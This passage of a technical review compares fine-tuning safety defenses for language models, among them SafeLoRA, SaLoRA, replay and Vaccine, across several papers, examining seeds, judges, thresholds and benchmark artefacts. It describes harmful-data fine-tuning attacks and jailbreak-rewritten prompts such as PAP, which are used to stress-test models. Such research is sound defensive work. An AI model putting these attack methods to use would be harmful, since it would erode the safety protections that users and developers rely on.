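The 4.0-point loss for Qwen-8B would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation between runs were below about 1.3 points, assuming the two checkpoints came from independent runs. For Llama-8B's 3.1-point loss, the limit is about 1.0. The variation may well be that small at such low rates, but nobody has measured it for these models. Because SafeLoRA acts after training, researchers could easily avoid most of this uncertainty by applying it to every plain LoRA checkpoint and reporting the difference for each one. The training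 seed would then affect both scores in each comparison.

### What the starting rates do to the gains

Before fine-tuning, Qwen-4B gave harmful answers to 27.0% of the prompts and Llama-8B to 5.1%. This gap overstates how much more room a defense has to show a gain on Qwen-4B, because safety-preservation gains are measured from the rate after undefended fine-tuning. Harmless training on GSM8K with plain LoRA lowered Qwen-4B's rate to 8.5%, and SafeLoRA lowered this to 6.9%. A paper that compared only the original model with the defended one would report an improvement of 20.1 points, of which 18.6 came from ordinary fine-tuning and 1.5 from the defense.

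On Llama-8B, the same training raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.1% to 6.9%. SafeLoRA lowered the rate by 3.8 points, more than twice that increase, so the defended model ended up safer than the original. The reduction is small in absolute terms, but it removed 54% of the harmful answers, compared with 18% on Qwen-4B.

The undefended rate was even lower with Science10k, where plain LoRA left Llama-8B at 3.6%. A perfect defense could have lowered that rate by only 3.6 points, while a bad one could have raised it by up to 96.4. Chance also works against a defense when the undefended rate is low. If a plain LoRA run happens to come out unusually safe, the defended version will probably look worse, even if the defense did no harm. The two clear losses in the table are in the two rows with the lowest undefended rates, which is where this effect would produce them. Only repeated runs could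 distinguish it from real damage.

Low rates also require larger tests. By the formula for statistical power given earlier, detecting a halving takes about 135 prompts per model when the starting rate is 27.0%, but about 880 when it is 5.1%. With HarmBench's 240 prompts, a defense that halves the rate on both models could therefore easily appear to work on Qwen-4B and fail on Llama-8B.

### One-letter answers, benchmarks and judges

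SafeLoRA's largest gains in the Canadian study are probably mostly measurement error. After training on ARC, Qwen-4B had a harmful-response rate of 48.7% with plain LoRA and 5.8% with SafeLoRA, an apparent gain of 43 points. For Qwen-8B, the rates were 35.8% and 18.6%.

The likely cause is that, as mentioned earlier, models trained on ARC answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labeled many of those replies unsafe. Similarly, a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to someone who wanted to destroy evidence of a killing, and Llama Guard marked that reply unsafe. Llama Guard evaluates the request and reply together, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that such odd pairs were too unlike its training data.

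They found that SafeLoRA reduced this incoherence in the Llama models trained on ARC and BoolQ. If it did the same for Qwen, much of the 43-point gain came from the model writing full sentences again, not from safer answers. The team recommends measuring perplexity (how poorly another language model predicts the text) alongside every harm rate, because a very high value is a sign that the answers may be nonsense.

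The results also depended on the choice of prompts. After math training, Llama-8B was well below its original rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 prompts that GPT-4o had classified as harmful in intent, so the two benchmarks lead to opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning made the model safer. The pooled rate does not resolve this disagreement because it depends on the mix of prompts, and 1,200 of the 1,840 come from the two BeaverTails sets and only 440 from SORRY-Bench. *LSSF* (2026), which proposes another way to restore safety after fine-tuning, also found that refusal rates under competing defenses varied considerably between prompt sets, especially with LoRA.

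The judges' results differed even when the answers were coherent. For models trained on Alpaca, the team compared Llama Guard, which labels content as safe or unsafe, with SORRY-Bench's judge, which labels whether the answer fulfills the request. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, since a model can respond to a dubious request without writing anything harmful. The two measures agreed more closely for larger models. For Llama-1B, harmfulness often fell between the first and the fifth pass while compliance rose.

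These comparisons of prompts and judges used plain LoRA. The published SafeLoRA results use only Llama Guard and the pooled prompts, so another judge might reverse some of the smaller gains.

A similar problem affects the 2024 results. After training on Alpaca, 86.7% of Llama 2's answers lacked a refusal phrase, but GPT-4 rated the answers' harmfulness at only 2.25 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Training on purely harmful examples produced a similar share (95.8%) but an average harmfulness of 4.66. Many of the Alpaca-trained model's answers were therefore not very harmful, and the 80-point gain calculated from refusal phrases exaggerates SafeLoRA's benefit. SafeLoRA still clearly made the answers less harmful, lowering the average rating to 1.09.

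### SafeLoRA as a baseline on six more models

Two papers from October 2026 compared SafeLoRA with other methods. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) propose a competing defense that freezes the weights most important for safety after rewriting them in a different coordinate system. They ran SafeLoRA with a threshold of 0.3 and a single seed, 42.

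The safety measure averages four attack success rates. One is for AdvBench prompts as written, and the other three are for versions that automated jailbreak methods had rewritten to get around refusals, which makes the test harder than a plain list of harmful requests. An attack counts as successful if the answer does not begin with a known refusal phrase.

| Model | Task | LoRA | With SafeLoRA | Gain | Change in task accuracy |
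|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 25.9% | 8.3% | 17.6 | −5.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | GSM8K | 21.6% | 3.6% | 18.0 | −6.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 12.9% | 4.9% | 8.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | 3.1% | 3.2% | −0.1 | +2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 8.2% | 6.3% | 2.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 5.8% | 3.9% | 1.9 | −3.3 |

SafeLoRA somewhat reduced both harm and accuracy in the two newer Llama models, which were trained on a set of harder math problems called MATH. The Canadian team found the same for Llama. Both reductions in harm are slightly larger than the sampling error for AdvBench's 520 prompts, which is about 1.2 to 1.5 points for this average. However, the many near-duplicates in AdvBench would make that error larger, and each result comes from one training run.

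AdvBench's unmodified prompts never succeeded against either of these Llama models, with or without SafeLoRA, so a paper that used only those prompts would have reported no gain. Almost all of the measured gain was against PAP, a method that rewrites requests as persuasive appeals. PAP's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 21.7% to 15.2% with SafeLoRA.

The Qwen result is also a floor effect. The rate without SafeLoRA was only 3.1%, so the test provides little evidence about whether SafeLoRA works on Qwen. The largest gain occurred where the undefended rate was highest. Kim and colleagues started from the Llama-3.1-8B base model and added their own safety training. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the rate was 47.5% without SafeLoRA and 10.3% with it, but SafeLoRA lowered accuracy by 8.9 points.

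Room for improvement does not fully explain the differences in SafeLoRA's gains. On Llama-2-7B, SafeLoRA lowered the attack success rate by 17.6 points after training on GSM8K, removing 68% of successful attacks. It lowered the rate by 1.3 points after medical exam questions and 1.2 after a harder version of ARC, removing 8% of successful attacks in each case, although the undefended rates were 16.1% and 14.1%. After training on news classification, the gain was 1.8 points, and accuracy fell by 9.6 points. Changing the safety data mattered about as much as changing the task. When the team repeated the GSM8K test with another safety dataset, the gain shrank to 1.8 points. The undefended rate was 13.9% instead of 25.9%, apparently because the team had already given the model extra safety training on that data. All of these results come from one model with one threshold, yet they differ more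 from each other than many of the gains on different model families do.

### Three tasks in a row on Mistral and Llama

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mainly tested replaying safety examples, but they also applied SafeLoRA to models that had learned three tasks in succession: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They took adapters they had already trained without a defense, in three task orders, and projected them with a threshold of 0.5. They tested the final models on 240 HarmBench prompts.

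| Model | Original | After three tasks | With SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, harmful answers | 5.8% | 38.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, refusals of harmless requests | 72.4% | 11.1% | 43.7% |
| Mistral-7B, harmful answers | 52.1% | 69.6% | 72.4% |

On Llama, the 18-point gain is well above the sampling error of at most 8 points. The second row of the table covers OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. SafeLoRA made Llama refuse four times as many of these. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado interpret this as a trade-off between safety and excessive refusal.

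Another interpretation is that SafeLoRA partly undid the fine-tuning. The original Llama model already refused 72.4% of the harmless requests. SafeLoRA moved the fine-tuned model 55% of the way back to the original model's rate of harmful answers and 53% of the way back to its rate of unnecessary refusals. Switching off part of the update would have this effect, though two percentages are not enough to prove it. The best check would be performance on the three tasks, which should also fall if SafeLoRA mostly reverses fine-tuning, but the study did not measure it.

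The Mistral result seems to show that SafeLoRA backfired, but the 2.8-point increase is well within the sampling error. The threshold also turned out to be crucial. For one of the three task orders, the team tried several values:

| Threshold | Harmful answers out of 240 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 186 | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 175 | 72.9% |
| 0.5 | 186 | 77.5% |
| 1.0 | 121 | 50.4% |

The differences among the first three rates could be due to chance. At 1.0, SafeLoRA projects every matrix, because a cosine cannot exceed 1, and the rate falls to just below the original model's 52.1%. So SafeLoRA can change Mistral's behavior, but at the usual settings it apparently projects too little to lower the rate noticeably. Because SafeLoRA works by restoring the original model, which already answered about half of the harmful requests, it can't be expected to make the model much safer than that.

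The threshold therefore matters as much to a SafeLoRA result as the model does. Hsu and colleagues used 0.35 for their summary experiment on Llama 2, Kim and colleagues used 0.3, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 0.5. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not report their threshold.

### Why model families might respond differently

Fine-tuning affects model families differently even without a defense. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared publicly available fine-tuned models with their originals. On its measure of excessive refusal, every Qwen model had become worse, by an average of 20.1 points, while the Llama models had improved by an average of 2.6 points. The fine-tuning datasets also varied, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the family, but it does show that defenses start from different problems on Llama and Qwen.

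SafeLoRA's effect on school math accuracy also differed between the two families in two independent papers. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoints beat plain LoRA by 6.3 points on Qwen-3-4B and 4.8 on Qwen-3-8B. Kim and colleagues found a gain of 2.6 points on Qwen-2.5-7B, though this is within sampling error. All four Llama models in these papers lost accuracy. One possible but untested explanation is that the Qwen models could already solve most of the problems, so fine-tuning on short human-written solutions taught them the expected answer format but weakened their reasoning. Undoing part of that update, as SafeLoRA does, would then help.

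There are also mathematical reasons why one threshold should not suit every model family. The similarity s depends on how evenly the developer's changes are spread across V's directions. Suppose V has 100 directions of equal size. C then shrinks every part of the update by the same factor, so s is exactly 1 and SafeLoRA will not select the matrix at any threshold below 1. If one direction is ten times as large as the others, s falls to about 0.2 for an update spread evenly over all 100, and SafeLoRA will select the matrix at a threshold of 0.5. The update is equally safe or unsafe in both cases, and only the developer's training of the chat model differs. The size of V matters too, because doubling V doubles C and therefore doubles whatever remains of the update.

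This follows from the formula, but it is not evidence that V differs in these ways between Llama, Qwen and Mistral. None of the four papers that tested SafeLoRA compares the shape or size of V across families. Hsu and colleagues instead suggest that Llama 3 needed more projection than Llama 2 because its safety training was weaker, so V contained less safety to recover. They base this on two models whose original harmful-response rates were 7.3% and 3.0%, a small difference from which to infer a general rule.

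The content of V is another possible cause. V reflects all the training the developer did between the base model and the chat model, including training in conversation, reasoning and other skills. If safety was only a small part of that training, V's main directions may have little to do with refusals. One way to check would be to replace V with a random matrix of the same size and shape. If the gain stayed the same, it would come from weakening the update and not from anything specific to safety. Scaling down the LoRA update would be an even easier comparison. None of the four papers includes either one.

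## Which models and seeds defense papers report, and how the same defense fares in rival papers

Several independent teams have tested SafeLoRA. For many other defenses, the main outside evidence is a set of baseline results that another team published to promote its own method. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how many models, training runs and prompts the team used, and these numbers vary widely across defense papers.

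### Models, seeds and prompts in nine papers

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the fine-tuning-stage defense of that name, which later papers often use for comparison. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a related method, GuardSpace. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proposed a method that aims to limit how many safety examples get worse during fine-tuning, rather than the average change. The table lists these three papers with six discussed earlier.

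| Paper | Models | Training seeds | Harmful prompts | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma | One result given | 330 | No |
| Rosati and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 7B and 13B, four Qwen models | 1 in the main results | 300 | Three seeds listed in an appendix |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | One result given | About 156 | No |
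| Bach and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | One result given | 382 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | One result given | Probably 250 | No |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 520, in four versions | No |
| Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 4B and 9B | 3 | 700 | Standard deviation over seeds |
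| Nikkumbh and colleagues, 2026 | Tiny Aya Global 3.35B | 3 | 291 | 95% interval |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 4B and 8B | 1 per LoRA setting | 1,840 | Spread over settings, not seeds |

This is a small sample of papers with overlapping results. The last two papers tested existing defenses, and the other seven proposed new ones. Five of those seven ran most of their detailed experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, even when they also reported headline results for other models. GuardSpace is typical. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on three tasks, varied the share of harmful data and removed parts of the method one at a time, but they tested Qwen and Gemma on only one task. Entesari and Fazlyab also ran most of their detailed experiments on one model, Qwen 3.5 4B.

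Two of the prompt counts are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues do not state theirs, but nearly all their rates are multiples of 0.4%, which fits 250 prompts. Li and colleagues tested on 30% of AdvBench, which would be 156 prompts, but several of their rates, such as 1.4% and 2.9%, do not match a whole number of answers out of 156. They may have used a slightly different number of prompts or averaged several runs.

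The GuardSpace paper shows how unreliable results can be without repeated runs. Its undefended Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 56% of the prompts when 10% of the training data was harmful, 34% at 15%, and 60% at 20%. More harmful data should not make a model safer, and the 22-point drop far exceeds the sampling error of about 9 points. The most likely cause is variation between training runs, including which examples each run contained. SafeLoRA's gain in the same experiment was 20.0 points at 10%, 0.8 at 15%, and 19.2 at 20%, so testing only the 15% mixture would have shown almost no benefit.

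### How SaLoRA protects the activations behind a refusal

To find out why the model refused less often after fine-tuning, Li and colleagues first trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat to distinguish harmful prompts with safe replies from harmless material. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer. They concluded that fine-tuning had altered the activations that normally lead to a refusal.

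SaLoRA tries to hold those activations in place:

1. Run the chat model on a few hundred harmful prompts with safe replies, and record the outputs of each weight matrix that LoRA will modify.
2. Find the 32 directions that account for most of those outputs, and store them as the columns of a matrix U.
3. Calculate C = I − UUᵀ. Multiplying by C deletes the part of a vector that lies in those 32 directions.
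4. Fine-tune as usual, but pass everything the LoRA adapter adds through C.

If B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values, the layer computes

h = Wx + C(BA − B₀A₀)x

Since UᵀC = 0, we have Uᵀh = UᵀWx. So for a given input x, the adapter cannot change the layer's output in the protected directions, whatever data the user trains on.

This guarantee covers one layer at a time, so adapters in earlier layers can still change x. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, 4,064 directions remain unprotected. The procedure also doesn't compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, so some of the 32 protected directions may be common to all text.

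GuardSpace filters the adapter's input, rather than its output, to remove the part that harmful prompts use. The adapter should therefore add nothing on the prompts used to build the filter. When Zhang and colleagues left out this filter, Llama 2's harmful-response rate rose from 3.6% to 52.0%, close to the 56.0% of plain LoRA.

SaLoRA's filter makes the user's task harder to learn. To compensate, Li and colleagues initialize the adapter matrices A and B from a part of the original weights that is especially active on the user's data. Without this initialization, SaLoRA was less accurate than plain LoRA on commonsense questions, so a team that leaves it out is testing a weaker method.

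The original safety test used one pass over Alpaca, with Llama Guard 3 as judge. These are the harmful-response rates at a LoRA rank of 16:

| Model | Original | LoRA | SaLoRA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 3.5% | 20.2 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 2.9% | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 8.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 31.7% | 50.8 |

All four gains exceed the sampling error, and SaLoRA also improved safety on every model at rank 32. On Mistral, the fine-tuned model was safer than the original. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakened the model's other features while SaLoRA preserved its safety features, making them relatively stronger.

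### SaLoRA in other teams' tables

The next table compares the original result with those from three rival papers. Each rate is the share of prompts or attacks that produced a harmful answer by that paper's own criterion.

| Source | Model | Fine-tuning data | LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Bach and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | Dolly | 24.7% | 3.4% |
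| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | MATH | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 25.9% | 30.8% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, half harmful | 89.4% | 89.5% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen 3.5 9B | GSM8K, half harmful | 68.1% | 71.0% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen 3.5 4B | GSM8K, half harmful | 63.7% | 65.6% |

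A fourth team, Zhang and colleagues, lists SaLoRA among its comparison methods but reports no figures for it. They explain in an appendix that they left it out because their attempt to reproduce it did worse than every other method.

In the table, SaLoRA gains about 21 points in one rival paper and nothing in the other two. Those two papers changed much more than the team running the experiment, so their results are not failed replications.

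Bach and colleagues followed the original SaLoRA setup most closely. Like SaLoRA's developers, they trained on general instructions without deliberately harmful content, built the safety filter from part of AdvBench and tested on the rest. Their result is good evidence that SaLoRA works under these conditions on a model its developers had not tried.

Both favorable tests may be somewhat too easy, however. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench prompts have a near-identical partner. In the original 70/30 split, at least three in ten test prompts would therefore be expected to have a near-copy among the prompts used to build the filter. Bach and colleagues built the filter from only 138 prompts, so the share in their test would be closer to one in eight. The gain was just as large in their test, so near-copies probably do not explain most of it.

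Kim and colleagues kept SaLoRA's main settings, including the 32 protected directions and the special starting values, but built the filter from a different set of harmful prompts. Nearly all the harm in their test came from AdvBench prompts rewritten to get around refusals, and the filter may not cover the activations these prompts produce. Li and colleagues tested one such attack, on Llama 3.1 after training on Alpaca, and found that SaLoRA stayed close to the original model. Kim and colleagues' results cast doubt on how far that finding extends, but not on Li and colleagues' main result for plain prompts.

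The two losses after MATH training, 1.1 and 0.7 points, are within sampling error. In at least four of Kim and colleagues' other comparisons, SaLoRA was also worse than plain LoRA, by 1.0 to 10.8 points. The 10.8-point loss occurred on Llama 2 with safety data from BeaverTails, and it appeared under all three kinds of rewritten prompt. All these comparisons use the same seed. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, as assumed earlier, only the 10.8-point loss is too large for the choice of seed to explain.

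Entesari and Fazlyab seem to have changed SaLoRA itself. They describe it as finding a safety direction and removing it from the gradient, which the optimizer uses to update the weights. The original SaLoRA filters the adapter's output instead. This matters because their optimizer, AdamW, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can put back some of what was removed. Their description also doesn't mention the original's special starting values.

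Half of the training data in their main experiment was harmful, whereas Li and colleagues had tested SaLoRA only on harmless data. The large harmful share doesn't fully explain the result, because SaLoRA's rates on three tasks were still within 2 points of plain LoRA's in a second experiment on Qwen 3.5 4B, where only 5% of the data was harmful. Plain LoRA's rates there were 7 to 12 points above the model's rate before this training, so SaLoRA had room to improve on them. The changed algorithm is the more likely cause, although only a run with the original code could confirm it.

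None of these papers repeated the original experiment with a new seed and the same models, data and code. The rival results limit the claim that SaLoRA protects models in general, but they don't contradict its results on Alpaca.

### Eight defenses on three newer models

The experiments by Entesari and Fazlyab are more informative about other defenses, because they ran each one with three seeds on three models. They first gave each chat model extra safety training on 5,000 safe replies. They then fine-tuned it on one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of movie reviews (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AG News) or solving school math problems (GSM8K). A classifier scored the answers to 700 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, and an answer counted as harmful if the classifier gave it a probability of harm above 0.4. These are the results for SST-2 with half of the data harmful, in percent,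 with standard deviations over seeds:

| | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 43.0 | 43.4 | 55.3 |
| After extra safety training | 35.0 | 54.6 | 78.6 |
| Fine-tuned, no defense | 54.6 ± 4.2 | 67.0 ± 2.3 | 91.0 ± 0.3 |
| Vaccine | 68.8 ± 3.2 | 60.1 ± 5.2 | 85.1 ± 5.5 |
| Booster | 66.5 ± 2.1 | 62.8 ± 1.1 | 89.4 ± 1.5 |
| SaLoRA | 54.0 ± 4.0 | 67.7 ± 1.3 | 91.0 ± 1.2 |
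| Lisa | 48.9 ± 5.1 | 61.2 ± 3.6 | 88.7 ± 1.5 |
| SafeGrad | 44.5 ± 1.5 | 60.4 ± 2.5 | 83.1 ± 0.7 |
| AsFT | 37.1 ± 1.3 | 52.9 ± 0.9 | 80.0 ± 0.9 |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3 ± 1.4 | 53.1 ± 1.5 | 79.4 ± 0.1 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's method | 34.0 ± 3.2 | 53.9 ± 2.4 | 77.6 ± 1.5 |

The extra safety training made two of the three models more harmful by this measure. Entesari and Fazlyab judge a defense by whether it keeps a model at the rate it had after that training, but for Llama that rate is 78.6%, compared with 55.3% for the original model. The rates are also much higher than the 5.1% that Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured for the original Llama 3.1 8B, though they used different prompts and Llama Guard as judge.

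The three defenses with the lowest rates on every model and task were the new method, SafeLoRA, and AsFT, which penalizes LoRA updates that depart from the direction of the developer's own chat training. Their gains of 10 to 29 points were much larger than the variation between seeds. SafeGrad's gains were smaller, at 6 to 14 points, but were also positive in all nine combinations of model and task. Nikkumbh and colleagues found SafeGrad gains of 7 to 9 points on a fourth model, so two independent teams, each using three seeds, have now found that it helps.

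The order of the top three is much less certain. The new method had the lowest rate in four of the nine combinations, SafeLoRA in three and AsFT in two. The new method was never first on Qwen 3.5 9B. Of the 27 pairwise comparisons between these defenses, three per combination, only one shows a significant difference at the 5% level in a t-test that allows for the small number of runs. In that comparison, on AG News with Qwen 3.5 9B, SafeLoRA leads AsFT by 50.9% to 54.7%. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 27. Three seeds were enough to separate the strong defenses from the weak ones, but not to rank the strong ones.

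On SST-2, Vaccine made Qwen 3.5 4B about 14 points more harmful than no defense but made the other two models 6 or 7 points less harmful. Only the increase is well outside the seed variation. The three seeds apply only to the fine-tuning, whereas Vaccine acts earlier, during safety training, which apparently ran only once per model and lasted 20 passes over the data instead of three. The bad result on Qwen 3.5 4B could therefore have come from a single unlucky safety-training run or from the longer training.

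On the math task, the defenses that kept harm low also limited what the model learned. Undefended fine-tuning raised Qwen 3.5 4B's accuracy from 17.0% to 63.3%. With SafeLoRA and AsFT, accuracy was 13.5% and 13.8%, so both prevented the model from learning the task. This supports the suspicion that SafeLoRA works largely by undoing fine-tuning. The new method averaged 26.7%, which the paper presents as the method's main advantage, but the standard deviation was 11.0 points. Another table in the paper lists a single run of the new method with 14.0% accuracy. One run at 14% and two at 33% would give the published average and standard deviation, so the model probably failed to learn the task on one seed in three.

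### The case for limiting bad outcomes

Many defenses keep a model safe by limiting its average loss on a set of safety examples. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that this is the wrong target, because a good average can conceal a group of serious failures. For each example i, they measure how much less likely the safe reply has become:

Δᵢ = log p_before(safe reply) − log p_after(safe reply)

A conventional constraint keeps the average of Δᵢ below some limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1. If 90 of 100 examples are unchanged and the other ten have Δ = 1, the average is exactly 0.1 and the model passes, although the safe reply has become almost three times less likely on a tenth of the prompts. The alternative, called a chance constraint, limits the share of examples that get worse by more than a threshold τ:

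share of examples with Δᵢ > τ ≤ α

The paper uses τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, so at most 5% of the safety examples may get worse by more than 0.1, and the model in the example would fail this test.

The argument holds when the limit on the average is loose, but a strict limit also restricts how many examples can have bad outcomes. If no Δᵢ is negative, the share of examples above τ can't exceed the average divided by τ. So if the average is at most 0.005, no more than 5% of examples can exceed 0.1. In practice some examples improve, and their negative values can cancel failures elsewhere, which is a better reason to distrust the ordinary average.

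The method Entesari and Fazlyab actually ran turns out to be an average constraint of this strict kind. Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, and a count of failures jumps from one whole number to the next. They therefore replace each example's contribution to the count, which is 0 or 1, with

max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0)

This is never smaller than the 0 or 1 it replaces, so keeping its average below α also keeps the share of failures below α. With their settings of β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the expression simplifies to max(10Δᵢ, 0), and the constraint becomes

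average of max(Δᵢ, 0) ≤ 0.005

Under the usual constraint, improved examples can offset worsened ones. The correction prevents this, but it gives every worsened example the same weight, whether its loss is slight or severe. The paper also describes an exponential version, which would give severe cases more weight.

At each training step, the method checks whether the planned change to the weights would violate the constraint and, if so, makes the smallest correction that prevents the violation. The guarantee assumes values calculated exactly over all the safety examples, but the experiments estimate them from ten examples at a time.

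The results do not show that the new constraint is better at preventing the worst answers. The paper measures how bad the worst tenth of answers are by reporting the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm probability over the 700 prompts. SafeLoRA, which is not designed to limit the worst answers, had a lower value than the new method in all six combinations of Qwen model and task, though most of those differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. The paper does not include the most direct test, which would be to run the same algorithm with an ordinary average constraint.

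The constraint applies to prompts within one training run, not to differences between runs. The new method's harmful-response rate varied more between seeds than AsFT's in all nine combinations, and more than SafeLoRA's in eight. Protecting a company that trains a model only once would require a similar rule for seeds, such as a harmful-response rate that 95% of training runs must not exceed.

### How much a rival's baseline row is worth

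Baseline rows are useful as replications because the people who produced them gain nothing from making the older defense look good. But they also have little reason to search for the settings at which it works best. Entesari and Fazlyab took the other defenses' settings from the original papers where possible. For their own method, they tried nine combinations of settings on Qwen 3.5 4B with SST-2, one of the nine model-task pairs in their main results. Copying published settings is reasonable and transparent, but those settings may not suit a new model or dataset.

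A good result in a rival paper's table is therefore stronger evidence than a bad one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival paper shows a clear gain 60% of the time if a defense works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. A clear gain then multiplies the odds that the defense works by 0.60/0.05 = 12. A result with no clear gain multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.4, so it takes almost three independent failures to cancel one success.

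Li and colleagues used Vaccine as a baseline, and Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 41.1% of the prompts with it and 11.7% without it. They suggest that the roughly 300 safety examples they used for Vaccine were too few. The experiment may therefore mainly show that Vaccine needs more data, although it looks dangerous from the table alone.

Results for the same defense in rival papers are also not always independent. Teams often copy an earlier paper's experimental design, as Zhang and colleagues did with AsFT's, so any weakness in that design affects several papers. Teams may also leave out an older defense that performed poorly. Zhang and colleagues disclosed that they had dropped SaLoRA after a poor result, but undisclosed omissions make the older defense's published record look better than it should.

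Agreement between differently designed tests is more convincing. On Llama 2 with GSM8K, AsFT lowered the harmful-response rate from 56.0% to 14.4% in Zhang and colleagues' test, and from 25.9% to 5.3% in Kim and colleagues'. But GSM8K accuracy rose from 23.8% to 26.0% in the first test and fell from 36.2% to 19.7% in the second, although both used the same penalty strength. AsFT's safety gain has held up better in these outside tests than the claim that it doesn't hurt performance on the user's task.

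The most favorable rival result in this group is for *Antibody*, which combines an alignment-stage defense with a fine-tuning-stage one. Entesari and Fazlyab found that it had a lower harmful-response rate than their own method in eight of nine combinations of model and task, including 47.0% against 77.6% on Llama 3.1 with SST-2. They report this in an appendix, separately from their main comparison, because *Antibody*'s safety training uses a different objective and many more passes over the data, which makes the source of its advantage unclear. Its results were also unstable on the math task, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points on Qwen 3.5 9B. Still, these large gains were found by a competing team using three seeds on each of three models, which is more outside support than most defenses have.

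## Replay of safety examples on Mistral, Llama and Gemma

In a study released in October 2026, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested replay, a defense that mixes safety examples into the user's data during fine-tuning. They used one training procedure throughout and varied the model, the seed and the order of the user's tasks separately. Their results are therefore easier to interpret than those of other papers, which usually change several things at once, making it hard to tell why a gain grew or shrank.

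### Supplied answers and matched outputs

Replaying an example can train the model either to write a supplied answer, such as a refusal, or to match the logits that the original model gave for the same text. Logits are the scores a model computes for every possible next word before turning them into probabilities. Matching them trains the model to keep its old behavior, including any faults, rather than to imitate answers that someone else considers good.

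The training minimizes

L = CE(f(X), Y) + β·CE(f(Xᵣ), Yᵣ) + α·MSE(f(Xᵣ), Zᵣ)

Here f gives the model's scores. X and Y are the user's prompts and answers, Xᵣ and Yᵣ are the replayed ones, and Zᵣ is the original model's scores on the replayed text. CE, the cross-entropy, is low when the model assigns the given answer a high probability, and MSE is the average squared difference between two sets of scores. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives a two-by-two design: no defense, supplied answers only (β = 1), output matching only (α = 1), or both.

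The replay set had 500 examples from WildJailbreak, a public collection of safety prompts with answers. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looks like a jailbreak with a helpful answer. The team kept a harmful request only if the original model already refused it.

The team reused the tasks (code, German news summaries and science questions) and the 240 HarmBench prompts from its SafeLoRA test, with 5,000 training examples per task. It tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B under all four conditions in three task orders with seed 42. It then repeated one of those orders with seeds 43 and 44, and ran two of the conditions, no defense and both ingredients together, in all six possible orders. As a further check, the team tested Gemma 2 9B under all four conditions in one order with a single seed.

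### The contrast on three models

These are the harmful-response rates in percent, averaged over three orders for Mistral and Llama:

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B, one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned, no defense | 69.6 | 38.3 | 15.4 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Output matching | 46.7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Both | 7.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The next table gives the share of harmless requests that the same models refused. The first number in each cell is for 500 prompts from OR-Bench-hard, and the second is for 250 from XSTest, an easier set of the same kind.

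| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B, one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.0 / 4.8 | 72.4 / 4.8 | 79.0 / 16.0 |
| Fine-tuned, no defense | 3.9 / 2.8 | 11.1 / 3.5 | 60.6 / 18.0 |
| Supplied answers | 66.4 / 28.0 | 77.2 / 24.9 | 91.6 / 26.8 |
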